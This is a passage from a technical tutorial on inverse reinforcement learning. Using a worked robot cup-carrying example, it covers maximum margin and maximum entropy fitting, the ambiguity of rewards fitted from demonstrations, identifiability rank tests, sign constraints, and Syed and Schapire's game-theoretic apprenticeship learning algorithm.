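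Imperfect demonstrations cause more trouble. Suppose a person takes B on six days and A on four. No choice of weights can make each option better than the other by a margin, so the demonstrations can't all be satisfied. Ziebart and colleagues argued that this happens often, because people make mistakes and planners leave out things that people can see. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, recommends margin methods for cases where one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives.

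### Maximum entropy fitting

Ziebart and colleagues treat the split between B and A as information. Their method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assigns every route a probability so that the average feature totals match the demonstrator's.

More than one distribution over routes may match the person's average totals. If there is a fifth route to the room, E, with totals of (6, 0, 2), halfway between B and D, then a person who always takes E has the same average totals as one who tosses a coin to choose between B and D. Ziebart and colleagues choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads the probability. Here, that distribution gives B, D and E a third each, because nothing in the totals favors any of the three.

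When actions have certain outcomes, the highest-entropy distribution has the form

P(route) = exp(w·f(route)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all routes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. Finding the distribution amounts to choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If f̄ is the demonstrator's average total for each feature, the average log-probability of a demonstration is

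w·f̄ − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z(w) is the sum of each route's totals times its probability, which is the model's expected totals. The gradient is therefore

f̄ − Σ P(route) × f(route)

or demonstrated totals minus expected totals. Maximum margin planning subtracts the totals of one planned path, and maximum entropy fitting subtracts an average over all of them. The objective has a single peak, so climbing the gradient can't get stuck on a lower one.

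At the true weights of (−1, −1, −1), the four original routes again have probabilities of 0.21, 0.57, 0.21 and 0.01. If the demonstrator has shown only B, the gradient is as follows.

| | Length | Laptop exposure | Person exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated totals | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected totals | 5.37 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Gradient | 0.63 | −0.63 | −0.46 |

The gradient is not zero, even though the learner starts from the right weights. Under the model, a person with these weights would take B only 57% of the time, but this person always takes it. Adding the gradient to the weights gives (−0.37, −1.63, −1.46) and raises B's probability to 91%. No route is longer than B, so the length gradient is never negative, and repeated steps eventually make the weight on length positive.

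The method works much better when the demonstrator makes mistakes at the rate the model expects. Suppose that in 100 demonstrations the person takes A 21 times, B 57 times, C 21 times and D once. The fitted weights are then (−1.02, −1.01, −1.01), and every sign is correct. However, the rarest mistakes strongly affect the weights. If the person had taken B 56 times and D twice, the weights would have been (−0.69, −0.78, −0.83).

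Ziebart and colleagues also found that maximum entropy fitting predicted the routes of the Pittsburgh taxi trips better than two other ways of learning the weights.

| Model | Average distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model of single actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
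| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning increased shared distance by 2.9 percentage points over travel time, and maximum entropy added another 3.5. Maximum entropy suits real drivers because it allows for noise in their choices.

The Boltzmann model of single actions has a less obvious defect called label bias. If three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, the model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route with its own first turn gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy fitting assigns probabilities to whole routes, so each gets a third.

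### Why the weights can grow without limit

When the demonstrator only shows route B, the gradient never reaches zero. A zero gradient would require the expected totals to equal (6, 0, 0), which happens only if B's probability is exactly 1, and any finite weights leave some probability for the other routes. Making the weights larger can therefore always improve the fit. Doubling the true weights raises B's probability from 57% to 79%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99.99%.

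According to *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2011), finite best-fitting weights exist if and only if the observed averages lie in the relative interior of the convex hull of the possible totals. The totals for the four routes are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a demonstrator who always takes B has averages at one corner. The averages lie inside the tetrahedron only if the demonstrations include every route at least once. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) shows that otherwise the fit keeps improving as the weights go to infinity in certain directions.

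This can happen even with a fair amount of noisy data. A person who follows the model exactly takes D about 1% of the time, so there is a 35% chance that 100 demonstrations include no D, in which case the unpenalised fit has no solution.

A computer that runs the fit anyway has to stop at some point, so the direction of the weights by then matters. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem in classifiers that can separate their training examples perfectly. They proved that the weights grow forever while their direction converges, very slowly, to the one with the maximum margin. The fit to B has the same mathematical form, so its direction approaches that of (0.28, −0.15, −0.36), the answer from maximum margin planning with equal losses. With only perfect demonstrations, maximum entropy fitting therefore ends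 up with the same preferences as the margin method, including the positive weight on length.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty such as λ‖w‖² from the objective. With λ = 0.001, the fit to B stops at about (1.8, −1.2, −2.2), which gives B a probability of 99.7%. The penalty keeps the weights finite, but it doesn't correct the sign. It also makes the overall size of the weights depend on λ, so their size is a poor measure of how strong the demonstrator's preferences are.

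Another remedy is to let the expected totals differ from the demonstrator's averages within some tolerance, because those averages come from a limited sample. Ziebart and colleagues note that this is equivalent to penalising the absolute values of the weights, with a heavier penalty on features whose averages are more uncertain. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) restricts the learner to a bounded set of linear rewards instead.

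### Computing the expected totals

A road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected feature totals without listing them. Their algorithm first works backwards from the end, adding up the exponentiated rewards of everything that could follow each action, which gives the probability of each action in each state. It then works forwards from the start, using those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over all states gives the expected totals.

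Random outcomes make this harder. Ziebart and colleagues handled them by multiplying each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions, on the assumption that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. This assumption can fail badly. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of an outcome worth 5 points and a 90% chance of one worth nothing. The first outcome gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁵, or 14.8, and the second gets 0.9, so the model assigns the first a probability of 94% instead of 10%.

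Later work mostly avoids this by maximising causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the person's choices and lets each choice depend only on what has already happened. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) also points out that when outcomes are random, maximising ordinary entropy is a non-convex problem, in which a search can get stuck, while maximising causal entropy is convex as long as the learner can observe the full state.

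A designer who uses existing code should also check how it computes the gradient. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) found that the published algorithms only approximate the expected totals, which the original authors confirmed, and that most code online repeated the approximation. Their exact version recovered rewards more accurately and could handle demonstrations of different lengths.

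### Which methods researchers still use

Maximum entropy fitting remains a common choice for linear rewards. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the 2008 objective and gradient unchanged, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the causal version to very large populations of interacting agents. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses maximum entropy rather than a margin-based method because maximum entropy allows for imperfect demonstrators and random environments. It replaces the weighted sum of features with a distance between the features and the reward parameters, so the objective is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak.

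Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is now used mainly as a starting point for theory. Ambainis and Lim built a quantum version whose computation per round grows more slowly than the original's with the number of features and actions, but much faster with the required accuracy. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, treat feature matching as a game in which one side picks a policy and the other picks the cost function that makes that policy look worst compared with the demonstrator's. Syed and Schapire had solved a game of this kind in 2007 with a multiplicative-weights algorithm. Junca and Leiva add a penalty for cost functions that differ from the designer's prior guess, which helps to choose among those that could explain the demonstrations.

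Recent work uses the margin idea more often than it uses the original planner. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) penalises a learner for each feature on which its trajectory fails to improve on the demonstrations by a margin. *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) learns the costs in an optimisation problem from good solutions, and its update is again the difference between a demonstrated solution and a computed one.

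*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* fits its planner's weights by maximum entropy, with λ = 0.001, and doesn't allow any weight to have the wrong sign. The average log-probability of the drivers' choices was −4.77 for random guessing, −3.79 with equal weights on all the features and −3.35 with the fitted weights. Equal weights achieved about 70% of the fitted weights' improvement over guessing. They benefited considerably from earlier design work, since the researchers had already chosen the features, scaled them to have comparable influence, and taken many of the preferred values, such as the distance between the vehicles, from the same drivers.

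## What the demonstrations leave open about the weights

If route B is the only demonstration, maximum margin planning and maximum entropy fitting both give length a positive weight, although the demonstrator dislikes long routes. Those weights make B the best route, but so do many other weights. The residual ambiguity is the set of all weight vectors that explain the behaviour once the designer has fixed the features. For a small problem, a designer can calculate this set exactly.

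### The weights that make route B best

B is a best route if no other route has a higher total. Subtracting the other routes' feature totals from B's gives three conditions.

| Comparison | Difference in feature totals | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| B with A | (2, −3, 0) | 2w₁ ≥ 3w₂ |
| B with C | (1, 0, −2) | w₁ ≥ 2w₃ |
| B with D | (0, 0, −4) | w₃ ≤ 0 |

Each condition restricts the weight vector to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through the origin. The three half-spaces overlap in a cone. The true weights, (−1, −1, −1), lie in this cone, and so do the weights (1, 0, 0), which describe somebody who likes long routes and cares about nothing else.

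The edges of the cone point along (3, 2, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (−6, −4, −3). The weights (3, 2, 0) fit a person who enjoys both walking and holding coffee over laptops. Under these weights, routes A, B and D each total 18 and C totals 15, so B is still a best route, tied with A and D.

The cone covers 23% of the directions a weight vector can point in, and 74% of the directions within the cone give length a positive weight. A learner that initially treated every direction as equally likely would infer from the choice of B that the person probably likes long routes.

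In a general MDP the conditions compare actions instead of whole routes. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write μ(s, a) for the expected discounted feature totals from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. The value of doing this is w·μ(s, a), so π is optimal if and only if

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that π takes there and every alternative b. This is Ng and Russell's matrix inequality with each reward written as a weighted sum of features.

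Brown and Niekum illustrate it with a grid of two rows and three columns, with γ = 0.9. The task ends in the top left cell. The cell beside it is grey and the rest are white. Let u be the weight on white cells and v the weight on grey ones. From the top right cell, the policy takes the long way round through white cells instead of cutting through the grey one, so

u(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ u + γv + γ²u

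which simplifies to v ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)u, or v ≤ 2.539u. The only other condition that matters is u ≤ 0, because an agent with a positive weight on white cells would rather wander around forever than finish. A grey cell must therefore be at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one.

A single demonstration can reveal less than the full policy. From the middle of the bottom row, the two ways to the goal are equally long, so a person who avoids the grey cell shows only that v ≤ u. The weights could then be equal, and a robot with equal weights would cut through the grey cell when starting from the top right. This demonstration leaves a range of 45 degrees for the direction of the weights, compared with 21 degrees for the full policy. A demonstration from the top right would have revealed as much as the full policy.

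### How a fitting method settles on one answer

A robot usually plans with one weight vector, so a fitting method needs a rule for choosing among the vectors that fit the demonstrations. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have not agreed on which rule to use. Margin methods choose the reward that gives the demonstrated behaviour the largest lead over the next best behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proposes maximising the lead over a poor baseline instead, such as acting at random. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses a centroid, an average over the set of possible rewards.

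Adapting these rules to the cup example, and scaling every answer to length 1, gives the following weights.

| Rule | Length | Laptop exposure | Person exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin over the next best route | 0.58 | −0.31 | −0.75 |
| Largest gap to a randomly chosen route | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.82 |
| Average of all consistent weights | 0.46 | −0.53 | −0.71 |
| True weights | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

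All three rules get the sign of length wrong, because none of the other routes is longer than B.

How the planner breaks ties is a second choice that can go unnoticed. Brown and Niekum state that a robot loses no true reward by using any weights in the set, unless they make the reward the same in every state. This also requires that no worse route ties with the demonstrated one. Under the weights (1, 0, 0), B and D both total 6. If the planner happened to list D first, the robot would carry the coffee past the person for four steps, for a true total of −10, even though the fitted weights are consistent with the demonstration.

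### Changing the units changes the weights

Rescaling a single feature can change decisions, even though rescaling the whole reward does not. Suppose the designer measures length in half-steps, so that B has a length of 12 instead of 6. The same reward functions still explain the choice of B, with the weight on length halved. But maximum margin planning picks the weight vector with the smallest norm that meets its requirements, so the new unit favors explanations based on length, because a smaller weight on length now has the same effect.

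| Unit of length | Fitted weights, converted back to steps |
|---|---|
| Steps | (0.279, −0.148, −0.361) |
| Half-steps | (0.5, 0, −0.25) |

When length is measured in half-steps, the weight on the laptop is zero, and the learner attributes B's whole advantage over A to its extra length. Suppose moving the furniture opened a seven-step route with three steps above a laptop. The robot fitted with length in steps would stay on B, which scores 1.67 to the new route's 1.51. The robot fitted with length in half-steps would take the new route, which scores 3.5 to B's 3.

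Changing the unit of length would not make the weight on length negative here. The shortest weight vector that meets the requirements is always a sum of non-negative multiples of the three differences between B and the other routes, and none of those differences has a negative first entry.

The result of treating all directions as equally likely also depends on the units. Measuring length in half-steps raises the share of consistent directions with a positive weight on length from 74% to 84%. Abbeel and Ng's convention of scaling every feature between 0 and 1 removes the effect of the designer's choice of unit, but the weights then depend on the largest value each feature can take.

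### A second set of routes

If the person always takes B, watching more trips across the same room adds no condition to the existing three. Suppose instead that the person carries a cup across another room, which has only two routes.

| Route | Length | Laptop exposure | Person exposure | True total | Total under weights fitted in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0.69 |
| Y | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 2.51 |

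The person picks X, accepting one step above a laptop to save six steps of walking. A robot with the weights from the first room, or with any of the other fitted weights above, would pick Y.

Once the learner sees the person choose X, it gains the condition 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 9w₁, or w₂ ≥ 6w₁. The first room required 2w₁ ≥ 3w₂. Together these give

2w₁ ≥ 3w₂ ≥ 18w₁

which is possible only if w₁ is zero or negative. The first room's other conditions then make w₂ and w₃ non-positive as well. A designer who already knew that none of the three features was desirable could have imposed these signs directly.

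The second room reduces the share of consistent directions from 23% to 5%. With the same margin of 1 over every rejected route, the maximum-margin weights become (−0.25, −0.5, −0.625), which have the right signs but the wrong proportions. If length has a non-zero weight, the two choices show that a unit of laptop exposure is between two-thirds and six times as bad as a unit of length. They also show that a unit of person exposure is at least half as bad as a unit of length, but they set no upper limit, because the learner has never seen the demonstrator accept any person exposure to avoid something else.

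Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity "experimental" because another experiment can reduce it. They use "representational" for the freedom to rescale the reward or add a constant to it, because no experiment removes that freedom.

The choice of environments can matter more than the number of demonstrations. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) considered a teacher who knows the true weights and wants a learner to act well in environments it has not seen. Their algorithm first picks environments that together reveal every available condition on the weights, then picks demonstrations within them. They generated 50 small grids with the same linear reward and different layouts, and kept 10 for testing. Learners taught this way lost no value on the test grids. Learners that received the same number of demonstrations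 from randomly chosen grids lost substantially more, even though those demonstrations came from slightly more grids (5.2 on average, compared with 4.3). The algorithm requires the true weights, so a designer who is still trying to find them can't use it to choose environments.

A learner can also get more out of the same demonstrations by assuming that the person chose them in order to teach. Brown and Niekum's version favours rewards under which the demonstrations would be both the best behaviour and a good lesson. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, with five features, it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard Bayesian method, but those demonstrations came from a teaching algorithm. Somebody who was just carrying coffee would not have chosen the room in order to teach, so the learner would infer too much from that choice.

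### Features whose weights no demonstration can settle

Suppose every route in the first room passes through exactly one doorway, and the designer adds the number of doorways as a fourth feature. The feature cancels out of every comparison between routes, so it is underspecified, meaning that the demonstrations are consistent with any weight on it. In maximum entropy fitting, its gradient is always zero, so the weight stays at its initial value unless a penalty on large weights pulls it to zero. Either value is arbitrary, but it will affect the robot's route in a building where routes differ in their number of doorways.

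A feature can vary from step to step and still have this problem. A designer might reward progress by measuring how much closer each step brings the cup to its destination. Every route then has the same total, which is the distance from the start to the destination. This feature is an example of potential-based shaping, with the potential equal to minus the remaining distance.

Larian and colleagues give a general version. They consider the span of an environment's feature differences, which is the set of all weighted sums of the differences in feature totals between pairs of possible trajectories. If a second environment allows a difference outside this span, then some wrong weights fit even unlimited data from the first environment but could be ruled out by data from the second. In the doorway example, every difference in the first room has a zero as its fourth entry.

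The original three features pass this test, because the three differences between B and the other routes span all three dimensions. The ambiguity in the cup example arises because a demonstrator who always picks the best route supplies only inequalities. A noisy demonstrator supplies equations. In the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, the logarithm of the ratio between two routes' probabilities equals the difference between their totals. Enough demonstrations would therefore establish that

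2w₁ − 3w₂ = 1,  w₁ − 2w₃ = 1,  −4w₃ = 4

and the only solution is (−1, −1, −1).

Redundant features are another source of ambiguity. Suppose the designer adds "clear steps", the number of steps that are neither above a laptop nor close to the person. On the four routes, this equals length minus the two exposures. The weights (−1, −1, −1, 0) and (0, −2, −2, −1) then produce the same total as each other on every route, but somebody reading the second set would conclude that length doesn't matter.

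The robot behaves the same under either set of weights as long as the relation between the features holds. The relation fails on a step that is both above a laptop and close to the person, which scores −3 under the first set of weights and −4 under the second. A designer can check the feature table for redundancy before collecting any demonstrations, but the check should include situations the robot might meet later as well as those in the training room.

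### When a measured volume of zero is misleading

The volume of the set seems a natural measure of the remaining ambiguity. An algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which Brown and Niekum examine, draws random weight vectors from a cube and computes the fraction that satisfy every condition. It repeatedly adds the demonstration that lowers this fraction most.

The measure fails when a demonstrator takes two equally good options. Suppose somebody blocks route B. Routes A and C are now joint best, with a true total of −7 each, and the person takes A on one day and C on the next. The learner concludes that A is at least as good as C and C at least as good as A, so

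w₁ = 3w₂ − 2w₃

All consistent weights now lie on a plane. They include (−1, −1, −1) and (2, 0, −1), which both satisfy the conditions from the original choice of B, so the demonstrations still don't show whether the person likes or dislikes long routes. The algorithm nevertheless reports that no uncertainty remains, because a plane has no volume and random sampling will practically never hit it.

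Brown and Niekum avoid measuring volume by listing the half-spaces that define the set for the whole policy, removing those that follow from the others, and picking demonstrations until they cover the rest. They compared this method with the volume-based one on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features.

| Method | State-action pairs shown | Wrong actions afterwards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
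| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Covering half-spaces | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 s |

The volume method stopped too early, and taking a hundred times as many samples only partly corrected this. Ties between actions were one cause. With ten or more features, the method stopped too early even for demonstrators who never alternated between tied actions, because random sampling estimates volumes badly in many dimensions.

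A designer could instead quantify the remaining uncertainty by calculating the lowest and highest values each weight can take, with the overall scale fixed. In the example with B blocked, this would show that the weight on length can have either sign.

### When linearity removes the shaping ambiguity

Without features, the shaping ambiguity remains even with unlimited data from a noisy demonstrator in one environment. Making the reward linear in the features removes this ambiguity if the only shaping term that is a weighted sum of the features is zero everywhere. The progress feature violates this condition because it is itself a shaping term.

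*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition for rewards that depend on the state alone. Behaviour determines such a reward up to an additive constant if and only if every non-constant potential produces a shaping term that depends on the action. This usually holds where people have real choices, since different actions lead to states with different potentials. It can fail in a corridor with only one way through, where moving some reward from one cell to the next, with an adjustment for discounting, changes no decision. Giving the two cells the same features can remove this ambiguity, which remains if the designer gives them separate features.

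### A rank test for two demonstrators

Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations from two noisy demonstrators with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant, if the demonstrators' environments or discount factors differ enough. This condition was hard to check in practice, but Rolland and colleagues showed how to check it by calculation and extended it to linear rewards.

The starting point is a formula for demonstrators who earn a bonus for varied behaviour, where λ is the size of the bonus:

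w·f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here f(s, a) is the feature vector, T gives the transition probabilities, and v(s) is the value of state s to the demonstrator, including future bonuses. A second demonstrator adds equations with the same w but a different v. With n states and d features, the unknowns are two sets of n values and d weights. The test puts their coefficients into a matrix with one column for each unknown:

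[ I − γ₁T₁  I − γ₂T₂  0 ]
[ I − γ₁T₁  0  f ]

These two blocks of rows are repeated for every action. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent columns. If the rank is 2n + d, the equations have only one solution, so the weights are unique. If some combination of the features is the same for every state and action, the rank can be at most 2n + d − 1, and a matrix of that rank determines the reward up to a constant.

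The matrix contains no observed behaviour, so a designer can run the test before recruiting any demonstrators. The test requires the transition probabilities of both environments, non-redundant features, and demonstrators who follow the noise model and have exactly the same reward.

Rolland and colleagues applied the test to a model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The model has 400 states, one for each combination of 20 levels of capital and 20 levels of productivity, and productivity fluctuates more in one environment than in the other. Without features, identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799, but the rank was 552. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the three weights were uniquely determined.

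The test without features failed because the firm can't influence productivity. Rolland and colleagues proved that if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the actions, no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward. For example, a person crossing the room with a cup can't change the weather, so a bonus for sunny days wouldn't affect the route. The three features solve the firm's problem because they can't express a reward for productivity alone.

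With transition probabilities estimated from data, the test can give a false pass, because tiny errors can raise a matrix's rank. For the version without features, Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin. The matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close it is to having a lower rank, must exceed

ε × √(2 × number of actions) × the larger discount factor

where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to about 2.5ε.

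A robot that only has to act well in a particular new environment may not need unique weights. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition that holds when every reward that fits the observed demonstrators leads to the best policy in the new environment. They tested it in a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward was never identifiable, because the agent can't control the wind. But once four demonstrators had acted under different wind patterns, any reward that fitted all four was good enough for other wind patterns too.

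### Tests with a deadline or an opponent

If the task has a fixed number of steps, one demonstrator in one environment can be enough to identify the reward. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) studied noisy demonstrators in this setting. The best action can change as time runs out while the reward stays the same, so each time step supplies further equations that the reward must satisfy. Their method first computes every change to the reward that would leave the policy unchanged. It then keeps only the changes that a weighted sum of the features can express. If none remain, the reward is unique.

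One experiment tested whether a policy determines the reward on a five-by-five grid with a deadline of 15 steps. In an open grid, the policy determined the reward up to a constant without any features. With a wall that left only one way out of the left column, the rewards in that column could change without affecting the policy. Restricting the reward to depend only on the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, made it unique in three of the four placements shown and left only an additive constant in the fourth. The constant remains when the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then add up to 8 in every cell and the features can express a constant reward.

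*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a similar rank condition for two competing players who both choose noisily. Checking it requires both players' strategies, so a designer must first observe, or at least predict, how the two play.

Shehab and colleagues' test assumes that the learner knows the policy exactly, and they leave limited demonstrations to future work. When demonstrations are limited, seeing a rare choice, such as route D, one more or one fewer time can still change the fitted weights considerably.

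## Using knowledge of which features are good or bad

A designer can know without demonstrations that more of a feature is better or worse. For example, a longer walk with a full cup is worse than a shorter one. The designer can encode this knowledge with a known-sign constraint, which requires the feature's weight to be non-positive if more of the feature is worse, or non-negative if more of it is better.

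In the cup example, constraining length alone is enough, because the choice of B then rules out positive weights on the other two features. The share of weight directions that explain the choice falls from 23% to 6%, close to the 5% left after the person's choice on the second set of routes.

### What the constraint does to a fit

With the constraint w₁ ≤ 0 and a margin of 1, the maximum-margin fit to route B becomes (0, −1/3, −1/2). Without the constraint, the fit would make the weight on length positive, so the constrained fit stops at zero, the nearest allowed value. Length therefore has no effect on the reward, and on the second set of routes the robot still picks Y, walking nine steps instead of three to avoid a single step above a laptop. Maximum entropy fitting to B also gives length a weight of zero, for the same reason.

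Requiring the weight on length to be strictly negative doesn't help by itself, because with a margin of 1 the robot picks X only if that weight is below −1/16. The rule for choosing among the remaining weights matters more. Averaging all the consistent directions gives (−0.32, −0.69, −0.65), and a robot with these weights picks X.

Another option is to fix one weight's value. *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar, 2018) treats one weight as known, which rules out the all-zero reward and sets the scale. It then fits the other weights by least squares, without sign constraints. In the cup example, fixing length at −1 makes the maximum-margin fit (−1, −1, −1), the true weights. The exact match is partly luck, because B's true lead over A and C equals the margin, but a margin of 4 gives (−1, −2, −2.5) and the robot still picks X. Knowing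 that length definitely affects the reward helps more than knowing that it is bad.

A designer might also have a rough idea of how large the weights should be. Junca and Leiva added a penalty for departing from a prior guess and tested it on a simulated shop that orders stock. The true costs were 3 for ordering a unit and 0.5 for holding one, and the sale price was 15. The demonstrator acted as if holding a unit cost 8, and the designer guessed 4, 2 and 14 for the three values. The method returned about 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1, along with a nearly optimal ordering policy. The estimated holding cost was much closer to the guess than to the true value, so good behaviour here didn't require accurate weights.

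### A game against the worst possible weights

Syed and Schapire use the known signs of the reward weights to choose a policy directly in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). They assume that every feature is good, so the designer has to negate the bad ones first. The true weights are then non-negative and can be rescaled to add up to 1.

The learner picks a policy ψ, which may be a random mixture of policies. An imaginary adversary then picks the weights that make ψ look worst compared with the demonstrator. The learner's best guaranteed gain is

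v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least, so the learner maximises its smallest gain. The learner can guarantee a gain of at least zero by copying the demonstrator, and a larger one if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature.

Suppose a clumsy person wanders off all four routes and gets totals of (7, 1, 3). All three features are bad, so the gains below are reductions in each total.

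| Route | Length | Laptop exposure | Person exposure | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Routes B and C each gain at least 1 whatever the weights. No policy can guarantee more, because the person had only one unit of laptop exposure to remove.

Feature matching would copy the clumsy demonstration's faults. None of the routes has seven steps, so an exact match is impossible, but the closest mixture takes D 75% of the time, B 17% and A 8%. It matches the person exposure of 3 exactly, and its true total averages −9.1, compared with −6 for B and −11 for the demonstration.

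### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A linear program can solve a small game of this kind directly. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so writing out the whole game is usually impossible. Syed and Schapire adapted an algorithm by Freund and Schapire that doesn't require writing it out. With k features, each scaled between −1 and 1, it works as follows.

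1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E, choose a number of rounds T, and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).
2. Give every feature a weight of 1.
3. Divide the weights by their sum to get w.
4. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s) and compute its feature expectations μ.
5. For each feature i, turn the gain into a score between 0 and 1, G_i = ((1 − γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2)/4, and multiply the feature's weight by β to the power G_i.
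6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are T policies, then return a mixture that picks one of them at random, with equal chances, and follows it all the way.

Since β is less than 1, a feature's weight shrinks most when the latest policy does well on it. The next policy is therefore chosen with relatively more weight on the features where the last one did poorly.

In the cup example, the weights are penalties per unit. The example shows the pattern with a simpler update that halves a weight for each unit of gain.

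| Round | Penalties (length, laptop, person) | Best route | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | B | 1, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | C | 2, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0.29, 0.57, 0.14 | C (tied with B) | 2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 | B | 1, 1, 3 |

The pattern continues, with B taken in one round out of three and C in the other two. The average gains are (1.67, 1, 1.67), and the true total averages −6.7. This is much better than the demonstration, though slightly worse than always taking B. The algorithm can't single out B, because somebody who cared mostly about length would prefer C.

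Each round requires the same two expensive computations as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, planning and computing feature expectations. But the number of rounds needed for an error of ε is only

O( ln k / (ε(1 − γ))² )

compared with O(k ln k) for the older algorithm when ε and γ are fixed. Going from 3 features to 64 multiplies this bound by less than 4, and Abbeel and Ng's by more than 30.

With enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture's value is very likely to be at least the demonstrator's value plus v* − ε. Feature matching also limits how far the learner can outperform the demonstrator, but this guarantee does not.

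### Good and bad drivers on a simulated highway

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm on a three-lane highway with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly, tried to hit cars and left the road on purpose.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
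| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |

With the fast demonstrator, the learner halved the collisions but didn't slow down to avoid the rest. Syed (2010) explains in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* that the true reward might depend only on speed, in which case any slower policy would be worse than the demonstrator's.

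The result for the bad driver depends on the designer being right about the signs of the weights. Abbeel and Ng's learner inferred a positive weight on collisions from a driver who was trying to hit cars. Syed and Schapire's features rule that preference out, so their learner treats the collisions as mistakes. This is sensible on a real road, but the learner can't detect when the designer has misjudged what the demonstrator wants.

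The algorithm can also run without a demonstrator if the designer sets μ_E to zero. On the highway, the resulting policy drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. In the cup example, this version minimises the largest of the three totals, so the robot takes A, whose largest total is 4. A's true total is −7, one point worse than B's.

### The same game as a linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, found a way to solve the game in one step without listing the policies. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the learner takes action a in state s. The program is to maximise y subject to

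y ≤ Σ φ_i(s) x(s, a) − μ_E,i  for every feature i
Σ_a x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ T(s|s′, a′) x(s′, a′)  for every state s
x(s, a) ≥ 0

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s and T gives the transition probabilities. The first line makes y the smallest gain. The second requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

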